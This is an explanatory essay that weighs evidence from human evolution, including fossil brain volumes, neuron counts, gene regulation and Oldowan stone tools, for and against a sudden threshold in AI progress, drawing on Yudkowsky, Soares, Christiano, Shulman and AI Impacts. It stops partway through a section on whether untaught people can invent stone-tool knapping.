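# Human evolution and cumulative culture as evidence about a threshold in AI progress

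## What is the argument from human origins to a sudden jump in AI?

Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor that lived roughly five to nine million years ago, and the two species still closely resemble each other in anatomy and brain layout. But chimpanzees survive in parts of equatorial Africa, where their future depends largely on human decisions. Humans live on every continent, number more than eight billion and have travelled to the Moon.

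Some writers treat this contrast as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that a fairly modest change to an ape brain gave one species control of the planet in a short evolutionary time, so a modest improvement to an AI system might one day have a similarly large effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the idea at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and he and his colleague Nate Soares still defend it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued against it. A common reply is that humans owe most of their power to language and culture, and that AI systems are in a different position because they learn from human culture from the start.

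### The chronology

Humans do not descend from chimpanzees, though people in this debate often write of the step "from chimpanzee to human" as shorthand. Both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. A hominin is any member of the human lineage since that split, living or extinct.

| Years ago (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.5 to 8.7 million | The human and chimpanzee lineages split |
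| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 2.8 million | Earliest known fossils of the genus *Homo* |
| 300,000 | Earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* |
| 10,000 | Farming |
| 200 | Industry |

The range in the first row is wide because researchers still disagree about the date. Geneticists count the differences between two genomes and convert the count into years, which requires a mutation rate and an average age of parenthood. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026), in *Parting ways*, pooled other teams' genome-based estimates, left out those too recent to fit the fossils, and arrived at 8.0 million, with a 95 percent interval of about 7.3 to 8.7 million. Some of the spread among published estimates comes from the age of parenthood. According to *Generation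 Length*, the older figure of 4 to 6 million years rested on ape generation times with no apparent empirical basis. Parentage tests on chimpanzees gave an average of 24.6 years, longer than geneticists had assumed. Longer generations mean fewer mutations per year, so the same genetic differences take longer to build up, which moves the split back to 7 or 8 million years ago.

### What counts as a jump

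Social learning, as opposed to individual learning, means learning from others by watching them, imitating them or being taught by them. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skill that people improve over generations until no one could have invented it alone. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text from a vast amount of mostly human writing, and in the process learns much of what the writers knew.

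Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability or influence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years. A slow takeoff would let researchers test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones and give governments time to react, whereas any safety methods would have to be ready before a fast takeoff began. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

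*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress. A discontinuity is progress on a stated measure far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts, the research group that published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human mental abilities.) The group's example is a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. Single advances equal to more than ten years of earlier progress are rare in the history of technology, and the group had verified about five.

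A threshold is a level of some input past which a small further increase changes the outcome greatly or starts self-sustaining growth. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with a nuclear reaction. Each neutron in a pile of uranium produces *k* new neutrons on average, so *n* rounds multiply the starting number by *k* to the power *n*. After a thousand rounds, a *k* of 0.99 leaves about one neutron for every 23,000 at the start, while a *k* of 1.01 turns each starting neutron into about 21,000. The physics is the same in both cases, and adding uranium raises *k* smoothly from one value to the other, so a threshold doesn't require a sudden jump in the input.

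### The premises

AI Impacts calls the inference the "hominid variation" argument (hominids are the great apes, humans included). Humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than other hominids, and yet the evolutionary distance between them is small. That suggests evolution ran into "discontinuous progress in returns, if not in intelligence itself" somewhere on the approach to human-level intelligence, and AI research may run into the same thing. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

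1. The biological change that separates humans from other apes was small.
2. The gain in power that followed was vast.
3. The gain came fast by evolutionary standards.
4. AI development resembles evolution in whatever respect produced the gain.

If all four hold, a small advance in AI may at some point bring a vast gain in power within a short time. The argument rests on one case, which could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

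Whether the biological change was small depends on what one counts. Yudkowsky and Soares count gross anatomy, since a human brain has the same parts as a chimpanzee brain and is three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring. The genetic difference looks less trivial than it once did. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either does not align with another ape's genome or aligns only in a complicated way. Much of that is repetitive DNA, which is technically hard to align, and nobody knows how much of it matters for the mind. The finding does not refute the first premise, but it is a reason to distrust any single percentage as a measure of how little changed.

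In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares measures the size of the gain by the best airspeed, altitude and cargo load that any animal has achieved. Each of these curves bends sharply upward once humans build machines.

A rough calculation supports the speed premise. Astral Codex Ten dates animal intelligence from the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and the human lineage from 7 million years ago, which is 1.4 percent of that time. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4 percent of some seventy years is about one year. Estimates of when the human lineage split off range from 5.5 to 8.7 million years ago, which changes the answer only to between nine and fifteen months. The post calls the comparison forced, and I agree, because there is no reason the two histories should run at proportional speeds. The calculation shows only that the human period was short relative to the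 animal evolution before it.

The inference from apes to machines depends entirely on the fourth premise. Christiano mainly disputes this premise, arguing that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. AI Impacts makes a similar point and finds the argument weak, but treats the larger question as open.

### Three versions

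People who make this argument have different events in mind, and each version leads to different expectations about AI.

One version of the argument holds that a larger brain gives disproportionately more ability. AI Impacts lists it separately, as the "brain scaling" argument. If size is the main thing that distinguishes humans from their relatives, developers should expect outsized gains from running AI on more hardware, and a jump would come from making an existing design bigger. AI systems have already grown by far more than the roughly fourfold difference in neurons between chimpanzees and humans. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a factor of about a thousand in four years, or five successive quadruplings. Parameters are not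 neurons, however, and nobody can say which quadrupling, if any, corresponds to the human one. A defender can still argue that most quadruplings have little effect and one has a large effect, since the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, with no comparable effect on the world.

AI Impacts objects on economic grounds that if extra hardware reliably produced disproportionately large gains, developers would have bought it already. A sudden jump therefore needs some reason why the opportunity for such gains would appear suddenly.

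Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the difference must lie in how the brain works rather than in its size. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that if a fourfold enlargement of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, were enough to make a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He does think the two kinds of change reinforced each other. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if better wiring had only let an animal do the same thinking with less tissue, the brain should have shrunk to save energy. It grew, so the improvements must have made each additional bit of brain more useful than before. Carl Shulman, who debated the matter with Yudkowsky in 2021, leans further towards size and experience as the main factors, though he grants that the biological evidence is inconclusive.

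In a second version of the argument, one new ability brought generality, meaning the range of different problems that a mind or system can learn to solve. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip flint and outwit other people, and the same brains could also build rockets and nuclear plants, though they were never selected for that. Soares expects that at some point an AI system will similarly start to generalise far outside its training material, and master physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate training in each. Before that point, AI would consist of useful specialists and interesting toys. Economic figures would give little warning, because on this view a machine with the generality of a chimpanzee is not worth much. The missing ability might be mundane, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and the ability to go on learning as candidates.

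Yudkowsky's earlier discussion draws the line between humans and chimpanzees more cautiously than the term "general intelligence" suggests. He notes that some people never manage to understand linear algebra, so humans can hardly have reached a level where they can think every possible thought. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees. This weakens the idea that general intelligence appears at a single threshold, but it also helps his argument by leaving room for further thresholds above the human level.

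In the third version, the jump began when humans started to accumulate culture. Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, defends this version in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (the "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when a system's abilities suddenly generalise). Very little of what an animal learned in its lifetime reached later generations, and this bottleneck tied progress to genetic change. Once humans could pass on significant knowledge, progress became vastly faster. Pope thinks this explains the whole jump and leaves no reason to suppose that minds in general improve in sudden leaps. This suggests that AI won't make a comparable jump merely by becoming a little cleverer, since a language model already receives much of the written record in training. A jump remains possible if AI systems have a similar bottleneck in passing on what they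 learn.

Yudkowsky had considered the cultural version in 2013 and found it the most plausible case for a gain that happens only once. He replied that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and with losses, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another, so we might be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". He then objected to his own reply that the first 1 percent may be worth more than all the rest. If so, a thousand individuals who share 1 percent of what they learn can outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything cannot outdo a hundred million who share 1 percent. He countered this objection with the example of the printing press, which came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought very large returns. These arguments don't give a number, but they show that another jump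 could be coming even if culture explains the human one.

Yudkowsky and Soares now say they do not know which change mattered. It could have been communication, abstract thought, a combination in which every part had to be good enough, or something nobody has thought of. They find this ignorance alarming because no one can tell how far today's systems are from the threshold. It also limits their argument, because the fourth premise refers to whatever produced the human gain, and it is hard to show that AI shares a feature nobody has identified.

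### Four quantities that might have jumped

Much of the disagreement over whether human evolution was "sudden" comes from people looking at different curves. They use at least four, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Quantity | In the human lineage | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Three- to fourfold growth in many small steps | Parameters and computing power |
| Individual ability | What one person can work out alone | What one system can do unaided |
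| Accumulated knowledge | Techniques, language, writing, science | The stock of text, code and methods that systems learn from and add to |
| Power over the environment | Farming, industry, flight | Economic, military or political influence |

One measure can grow smoothly while another jumps. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

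Conversely, a sudden rise in human power over the environment need not reflect a sudden change in the brain, though Soares's flight records are easily read that way. Until the first balloon flights of 1783, people could get only as high as they could climb. *Homo sapiens* had by then existed for some 300,000 years, so the rise in the altitude record was real but came far too late for a change in the brain to be its immediate cause. The economist Robin Hanson, whose dates for farming and industry Yudkowsky quotes, counts both as transitions to a faster mode of growth, in the same series as the arrival of humans, yet neither required a new kind of brain.

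It is difficult to divide the credit for human success between individual brains and accumulated culture. Yudkowsky compares the problem to an investment portfolio with a known total return, where the more the shares earned, the less the bonds can have earned. If large populations and writing explain why humans have nuclear weapons, then superior individual brains explain correspondingly less. An obvious objection is that these causes depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could somehow transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not arrive at linear algebra in a million years. AI Impacts names two empirical findings that could make the argument compelling. The first is that individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognition, which evolution was at least indirectly favouring. The second is that this individual superiority, rather than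 the sharing of innovations, accounts for human success.

### Zero to one, or more and more general

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the dispute when he joined the written discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky on 22 September 2021. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a single underlying driver of impact on the world, which one might call general cognition, is either absent or at human level or above, with no intermediate levels. On this view, rats, dogs and chimpanzees may be impressive in their ways but lack it, and it first appeared between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano's view, which Shah thought might be closer to his own, is that there is no such driver, or that it appears well before human level. On Christiano's view, there are only heuristics (rules of thumb for solving problems) that become increasingly general and have more impact as they do.

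Shah concluded from this that the two sides may be unable to find a bet that pays out before the jump, because they expect much the same things up to that point. Shulman had proposed a partial test the evening before, which was to look for a huge kink in the curves that track AI performance on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The kink would count only if it came from one local discovery and not from larger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he would not predict them within three years.

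Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added a correction that makes Shah's contrast less clear. By then, she understood Yudkowsky to place the giant innovation somewhere between the dinosaurs and some early primate or bird, rather than between chimpanzees and humans, and to think it had allowed those lines to gain more from larger brains. If so, the chimpanzee lineage had it too, and Cotra asked why its counterpart in AI should still lie in the future. She suggested the counterpart might be the neural network, which she dated to the 1960s, or backpropagation, the standard method of training one, which she dated to the 1980s.

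## How much did the brain change, and how fast?

Brains do not fossilise, but a brain fills its skull closely enough that we can estimate its size from the space inside. The published figures look more exact than they are. One skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 millilitres (ml) by water displacement and 959 ml by scan. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, 2023) reports both numbers, along with averages for the hominin species that have at least one measurable skull. Some of those averages follow. For comparison, chimpanzees average 405 ml.

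| Species | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 461 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
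| *Homo sapiens*, recent | 1,330 | more than 500 |

The brain grew very little in the first few million years of hominin evolution. *Sahelanthropus* lived about 7 million years ago, and *A. afarensis*, some 3 to 4 million years later, had a brain only about a fifth larger. The australopiths (the early upright-walking hominins of the genera *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*) still had brains of the size expected for a primate of their weight, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, which dates the steep upturn to the appearance of *Homo* around 2.5 million years ago. Average brain size rose 3.4-fold from *A. afarensis* to the people of the last Ice Age. It has since fallen by about 11 percent, so farming, writing and industry all came after brain size had peaked.

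### Gradual growth or steps

The average brain size of all hominins alive at one time can rise even if no species' brain is growing. A new species with a larger brain may appear, or a small-brained one may die out, as *Paranthropus* did in East Africa about 1.4 million years ago. So the dispute over brain growth involves two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether growth was steady or came in bursts, and the second is whether it happened within species or through one species replacing another.

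Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tried to separate the two. They fitted six models to the brain volumes of skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old, including steady growth, random drift and two plateaus with a step between them. Steady growth fitted best by far for hominins as a whole. They then divided the record into slices of 300,000 years and estimated how much of the increase took place inside lineages that survived from one slice to the next. It was 88 percent if they recognised few species and 64 percent if they recognised many. The difference is a reason for caution, because a researcher who splits one species with a growing brain into two turns growth within a species into a step between species.

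Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed 285 skulls and accounted for body size. The age, species and body weight of many fossils are uncertain, so they built 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and ran each model on every version, each with a different candidate family tree. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier ones. Once the models accounted for body size and this increase within species, brain size showed no further trend over time from one species to the next. The increase within species was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

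This result contradicts the older view that brain size stood still for long periods and grew suddenly whenever a new species formed. Its weak point is the data on body weight. The team had no individual weight estimate for 184 of the skulls, so it gave each a random value from the range known for its species, which would tend to blur any link between brain and body size within a species. However, the team reached the same conclusions when it filled the gaps by another method and when it sorted the fossils into species in other ways.

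Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, argues that the brain grew in leaps. He plotted 193 fossils and used a computer to find the dates at which a line through them should bend. The bends fell at 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. In ml per million years, volume grew by about 25 before the first bend, 431 between the two, and 1,765 after the second. These are large changes of pace, but "leap" is a strong word for them, because the method joins straight lines end to end and so can detect a change in slope but not a jump in volume. The more recent bend is also poorly dated, with a standard error of 64,000 years.

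Gingerich (2022) analysed a larger set of 233 skulls in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. He found that brain size was roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose again until the end of the Ice Age. This pattern appeared only when he grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals. In the ungrouped data, the series as a whole moved around less than a random walk would.

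### How gaps make and hide steps

Gaps in the fossil record can make steady brain growth look sudden, and imprecise dates can make a burst of growth look gradual. Suppose brains in some population grew evenly from 600 to 900 ml over half a million years, but the only surviving skulls come from the beginning and the end. The record will show a jump of 300 ml. Now suppose all the growth took place in 10,000 years, but the skulls can be dated only to the nearest 100,000. Skulls from before and after the burst will be grouped together, and the averages over time will form a gentle slope. Weber concedes the first problem, noting that an archaeologist 40,000 years from now would see the past century of computing as one giant leap, though the people who lived through it saw many small advances.

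Du and colleagues suspect that the second problem affects their own result. They calculated how fast brains should grow under selection of ordinary strength with the formula (1 + *eβ*)^*t*, where *β* is the strength of selection, *e* is how readily the trait responds to it, and *t* is the number of generations. With *β* = 0.28, *e* = 0.00006 and 11,110 generations (300,000 years), the formula gives growth by a factor of 1.2. Within lineages, they observed slower growth than this in all but one slice. Selection weak enough to match the observed average would be hard to distinguish from no selection. They therefore think brains grew in episodes separated by standstills or random drift, and that these periods were too short for the fossil record to resolve.

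Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, fitted six models of evolution to the shape and overall size of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. On the main measure of how the braincase expanded in the line leading to living people, a random walk received a weight of 0.96 out of 1, and steady selection for expansion received 0.04. These weights don't rule out steady selection, because the scoring penalises a model for each extra quantity it estimates, and this line contained only six groups of skulls. Before the penalty, steady selection fitted slightly better. Hubbe and Harvati accept that they may have too few groups to test for bursts of change. They also measured the outside of the skull, where brow ridges add to the size.

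*Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) offers a way to reconcile most of these findings. A weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. If each step has a bias *m* and random scatter *s*, then over *n* steps the bias adds up to *nm*, but the scatter grows only to about *s*√*n*. With a bias one-tenth the size of the scatter, the trend is hard to see after ten steps and matches the noise after a hundred. On this account, the human case stands out mainly for how long the pressure lasted, since most directional episodes that palaeontologists find in other lineages are either rare or too brief to resolve.

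The dispute matters less for the argument about AI than its intensity suggests, because even Gingerich's faster phase of growth lasted some 500,000 years, or about 20,000 generations. Nobody has found a sudden tripling of the brain. If human *ability* jumped, either it did so while brain size was rising fairly smoothly, or the decisive change left no trace in brain size.

### A large primate brain

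Two brains of the same volume can hold very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel co-developed a way to estimate the number by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a small sample. Brain mass rises roughly with the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a rodent brain about forty times as heavy, but a primate brain only about thirteen times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's weighs 76 grams, yet the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

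*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain because it has the mass one would predict for a primate with that many neurons. The balance of neurons between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion of its neurons, or 19 percent, are in the cortex, and most mammals fall between 12 and 25 percent. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which is usually given as 86 billion, compared with 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees (*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*).

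The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than it is usually taken to be. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four brains, all from men, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. The only other study he could find, of five elderly women, gave 62 to 72 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. In that second group, a brain of 1,014 grams had 72 billion neurons, while one of 1,386 grams had only 62 billion. The human total could therefore be from a little over two to a little over three times the chimpanzee's, which is below the fourfold difference often cited in the AI debate. The chimpanzee figure is also uncertain, because counts for other species rest on a few animals too.

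"Scaled-up" also has a narrow meaning here. It describes how neurons, mass and broad regions relate to one another, but not how the neurons are connected, how long they take to mature or which genes are active in them. A brain could fit all these scaling rules and still run a new kind of process.

### Shape, growth and gene regulation

Fossils also show that *Homo sapiens* has a rounded braincase, whereas Neanderthals reached a similar volume inside the long, low skull of earlier *Homo*. Childhood grew longer, and more of the brain's growth happens after birth in humans than in chimpanzees, which gives experience more time to shape it. It is unclear when childhood lengthened, because the evidence comes from dental development in only a handful of fossil individuals.

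Genetic evidence points to changes in gene regulation, meaning when, where and how strongly genes are active. Human accelerated regions are short stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other mammals over tens of millions of years but changed unusually fast in the human lineage. There are thousands, and most do not code for proteins. Many regulate nearby genes, a good number of which are active in the developing brain.

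In 2025 a team led by Debra Silver at Duke University reported in *Nature* that mice given the human version of one of these switches, called HARE5, grew a larger cortex with more neurons. In human and chimpanzee cells, four small human-specific changes made the switch more active, which led the cells that produce neurons to divide more. This shows how a tiny genetic change can enlarge a brain, and it supports the premise that the biological difference between humans and other apes could be small. It is weak evidence about ability, because we can't infer from a larger mouse cortex how the same change affected the thinking of early hominins, who carried it alongside many others.

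### Does size track ability?

The extinction of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago shows that a brain of human size was not enough for a species to take over the planet. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 ml, which is larger than the average for recent humans, and their range of 1,172 to 1,740 ml overlaps almost entirely with that of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Their extinction is poor evidence that they were less intelligent, because smaller populations or bad luck could account for it.

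*Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, is the opposite case. Its one measured skull had a capacity of 426 ml, about the same as a chimpanzee's, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits the species with sophisticated tools and perhaps navigation. A small body needs less brain to run it, which partly explains how so small a brain could be enough. If the species descended from a larger-brained *Homo*, as some researchers believe, its brain may have kept working in an advanced way as it became much smaller. Tattersall doubts that the species belongs in *Homo*.

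*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 465 to 610 ml. In 2023 Lee Berger and his team announced that the species had buried its dead and engraved the walls of a cave. Other archaeologists replied that the team had not ruled out natural explanations for the position of the bones, or shown who made the marks and when. If Berger is right, a brain a little larger than an ape's was enough for behaviour that most people had attributed only to large-brained humans. The claim is too contested to be strong evidence in an argument about AI.

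Living people's brains also vary a good deal. Studies have found people with twice as many cortical neurons as others in the same sample, though some of that spread may be counting error. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman puts the correlation between brain volume and cognitive test performance at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for measurement error. Squaring that correlation shows that brain volume accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in performance, so most of the variation must have other sources. It is harder to say how much size mattered in the much larger step from ape to human, because brain size, brain wiring and upbringing all changed together.

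### Yudkowsky on the return to brain tissue

Yudkowsky bases his case for better wiring in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on the marginal returns to brain size, meaning the net effect of one more gram of brain on the number of offspring. Selection favours an extra gram only if it increases that number, so a brain that stays the same size for a long time is probably near the point where another gram would not. When the hominin brain then grew, something must have raised the benefit of an extra gram enough for selection to favour it. Yudkowsky suggests that this was better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.

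The fossil figures support his assumption that evolution can easily enlarge a brain. At the rate that Du and colleagues calculate for ordinary selection, a brain triples in size in a little under two million years, and primates had tens of millions. Gingerich's rates also support it, since the typical change from one generation to the next was more than a thousand times as fast as the net change over the whole period. Evolution could have built a large brain sooner, so the question is why selection did not favor one.

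The step from a growing brain to better algorithms needs more care, and a small model (not Yudkowsky's own) shows why. Let *N* be the amount of brain tissue, *a* the quality of its algorithms and *c* the cost of a unit of tissue. The useful thinking done is *aN*, and the benefit to the animal is some function *f*(*aN*). Selection pushes *N* towards the value that makes *f*(*aN*) − *cN* as large as possible. What better algorithms do to brain size then depends on the shape of *f*:

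- If benefits grow as the square root of thinking, the best size is *a*/(4*c*²), so doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles the brain.
- If benefits grow as the logarithm of thinking, the best size is 1/*c*. The quality of the algorithms drops out, and the brain stays as it was.
- If benefits level off at a ceiling, sufficiently good algorithms make the brain shrink.

So if better algorithms did make the brain grow, the returns to thinking must have diminished more slowly than logarithmic returns do. That would count against a standard argument that an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) won't happen. The argument is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that most hard problems require exponentially more computation for each equal step of improvement, so an AI working on itself would soon stall.

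But the same model allows the brain to grow with no change in algorithms. If brain tissue needs less of the animal's energy supply, *c* falls, and the best size rises in the first two cases. Herculano-Houzel's work suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other apes, and Hubbe and Harvati suggest that meat and cooking may have eased a constraint. A change in the animal's surroundings can also raise the benefit of thinking. A hominin with skilled companions to learn from gets more out of a good memory than one without them, and Püschel and colleagues note that accelerating growth is consistent with a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. The fossils show that the balance between the benefits of a larger brain and the demands of maintaining it shifted, but not that a change in algorithms caused the shift.

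Yudkowsky also argues from the timetable. If cognitive progress required exponentially more effort, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yet going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Gingerich's dates are consistent with this, since his two phases of growth lasted roughly 500,000 and 700,000 years. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also measures evolutionary effort in years, though a larger population tries out more mutations in the same time, and it gives no measure of how much better *Homo sapiens* thinks than *Homo erectus* did. Brain volume grew by a factor of about 2.2 in the earlier stage and 1.6 in the later one, but volume is an input to cognitive ability, not a measure of it.

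### Shulman on scale, and Cotra's question

In the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman also asks why large brains came so late. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human and an orca at least 60 times, so either could run a human-sized brain on a small fraction of its energy. Perhaps intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands. Shulman makes a rough comparison with human work, where IQ correlates at about 0.6 with success in science and 0.2 with success in simple manual labour. If the figure for an elephant or an orca is 0.05 to 0.1, intelligence benefits it four to ten times less. But these animals outweigh humans by more than that, so the lower benefit is not a full explanation, though the slower metabolism of large bodies narrows the gap. He says he does not find the available explanations fully satisfying.

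Part of his answer is that primates and birds pack their neurons unusually tightly. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and Shulman suggests the elephant needs them for its trunk. The human cortex has half the mass of the elephant's but about three times as many neurons. Tight packing also shortens the distance signals travel, so a primate brain can coordinate its parts faster than a whale brain with a similar number of neurons.

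Shulman calls this an innovation in hardware rather than software. That fits his leaning towards size and experience as the main factors. He sees both at work in machine learning too, along with what the training rewards. Brain volume explains only a minority of the genetic differences in human intelligence, but he suggests that other traits consistent with this view could explain the rest, such as a longer childhood, more curiosity about abstract questions and more willingness to follow a long chain of thought. These traits change how much a brain learns and what it spends its time on, and none of them requires a new algorithm.

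His account also bears on Cotra's question of why, if the innovation is so old, its AI counterpart should still be in the future. If the innovation was tight packing of neurons, the nearest counterpart is the dense, fast chip, which already exists, as do Cotra's own candidates for the counterpart. In either case, the human lineage had the innovation for tens of millions of years before it evolved a bigger brain from the same kinds of parts.

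A defender of the sudden jump can answer that an old innovation may take a long time to have large effects, and that AI may already have its key ingredient but not yet be large enough for it to matter. This reply is coherent, but it changes the forecast. The warning would then be about ordinary growth in computing power and training, rather than a missing insight that some laboratory might stumble on next year. People can measure that growth as it happens, but they don't know at what point its consequences would become much larger.

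## Does the archaeological record show a sudden change in behaviour?

A change in hominins' abilities might show in what they made even if it didn't show in their brain size. Archaeologists look for it mainly in stone tools, because stone survives where wood, hide and fibre rot. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the evidence, most of it from Africa, and gives roughly these dates for the oldest examples.

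| Innovation | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Flaked stone tools (Lomekwi, Kenya) | 3.3 million |
| Oldowan tools | 2.9 million |
| Handaxes | 1.76 million |
| Systematic manufacture of bone tools | 1.5 million |
| First prepared cores | 900,000 |
| Use of fire | 780,000, and possibly 1.5 million |
| Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears | at least 400,000 |
| Levallois flaking, a refined use of prepared cores | 280,000 to 320,000 |

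These dates are spread over three million years with no obvious cluster, and Key describes the transitions as gradual and overlapping. But a list of first appearances counts every invention equally, so it can't show whether one was far harder than the others or changed how later inventions came about.

### Early tools and their long stability

The Oldowan takes its name from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Its makers struck one stone (the core) with another to knock off sharp flakes, which they used for butchering animals and probably for processing plants. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) reports the excavation of three layers of these tools at Namorotukunan in Kenya, dated to about 2.75, 2.60 and 2.44 million years ago. Together the layers held 1,290 stone artefacts.

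The toolmakers worked in much the same way throughout. They chose chalcedony, a fine-grained stone that breaks predictably, far out of proportion to its share of the nearby gravels, and they rarely turned the core as they struck flakes from it. Meanwhile the region dried out, and estimated rainfall fell from as much as 855 millimetres a year to under 300. The technique persisted through this change for some 300,000 years. That is about 12,000 generations at 25 years each, and about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

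Other sites fit this picture, with exceptions. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* describes simple flaking that stayed the same while rivers, lakes and volcanic deposits repeatedly changed the landscape. But *The Unknown Oldowan* reports standardised small obsidian tools from Ethiopia, about 1.7 million years old, which are hard to reconcile with a technology that never changed.

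It isn't clear what this stability means. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. Unbroken teaching and learning would produce that pattern, but so would a skill so easy to reinvent that it reappeared soon after every loss.

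### Can untaught people make these tools?

Earlier experiments had shown that people learn to make stone tools better when someone teaches them, but not that teaching is necessary. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tested whether people could work out knapping (shaping stone by striking it) without being taught. They recruited 28 adults in a German town and tested them one at a time, for up to four hours each. Each participant got a glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a block of granite and a reward in a box held shut by a rope. The experimenters followed a script that never mentioned cutting or stone tools.

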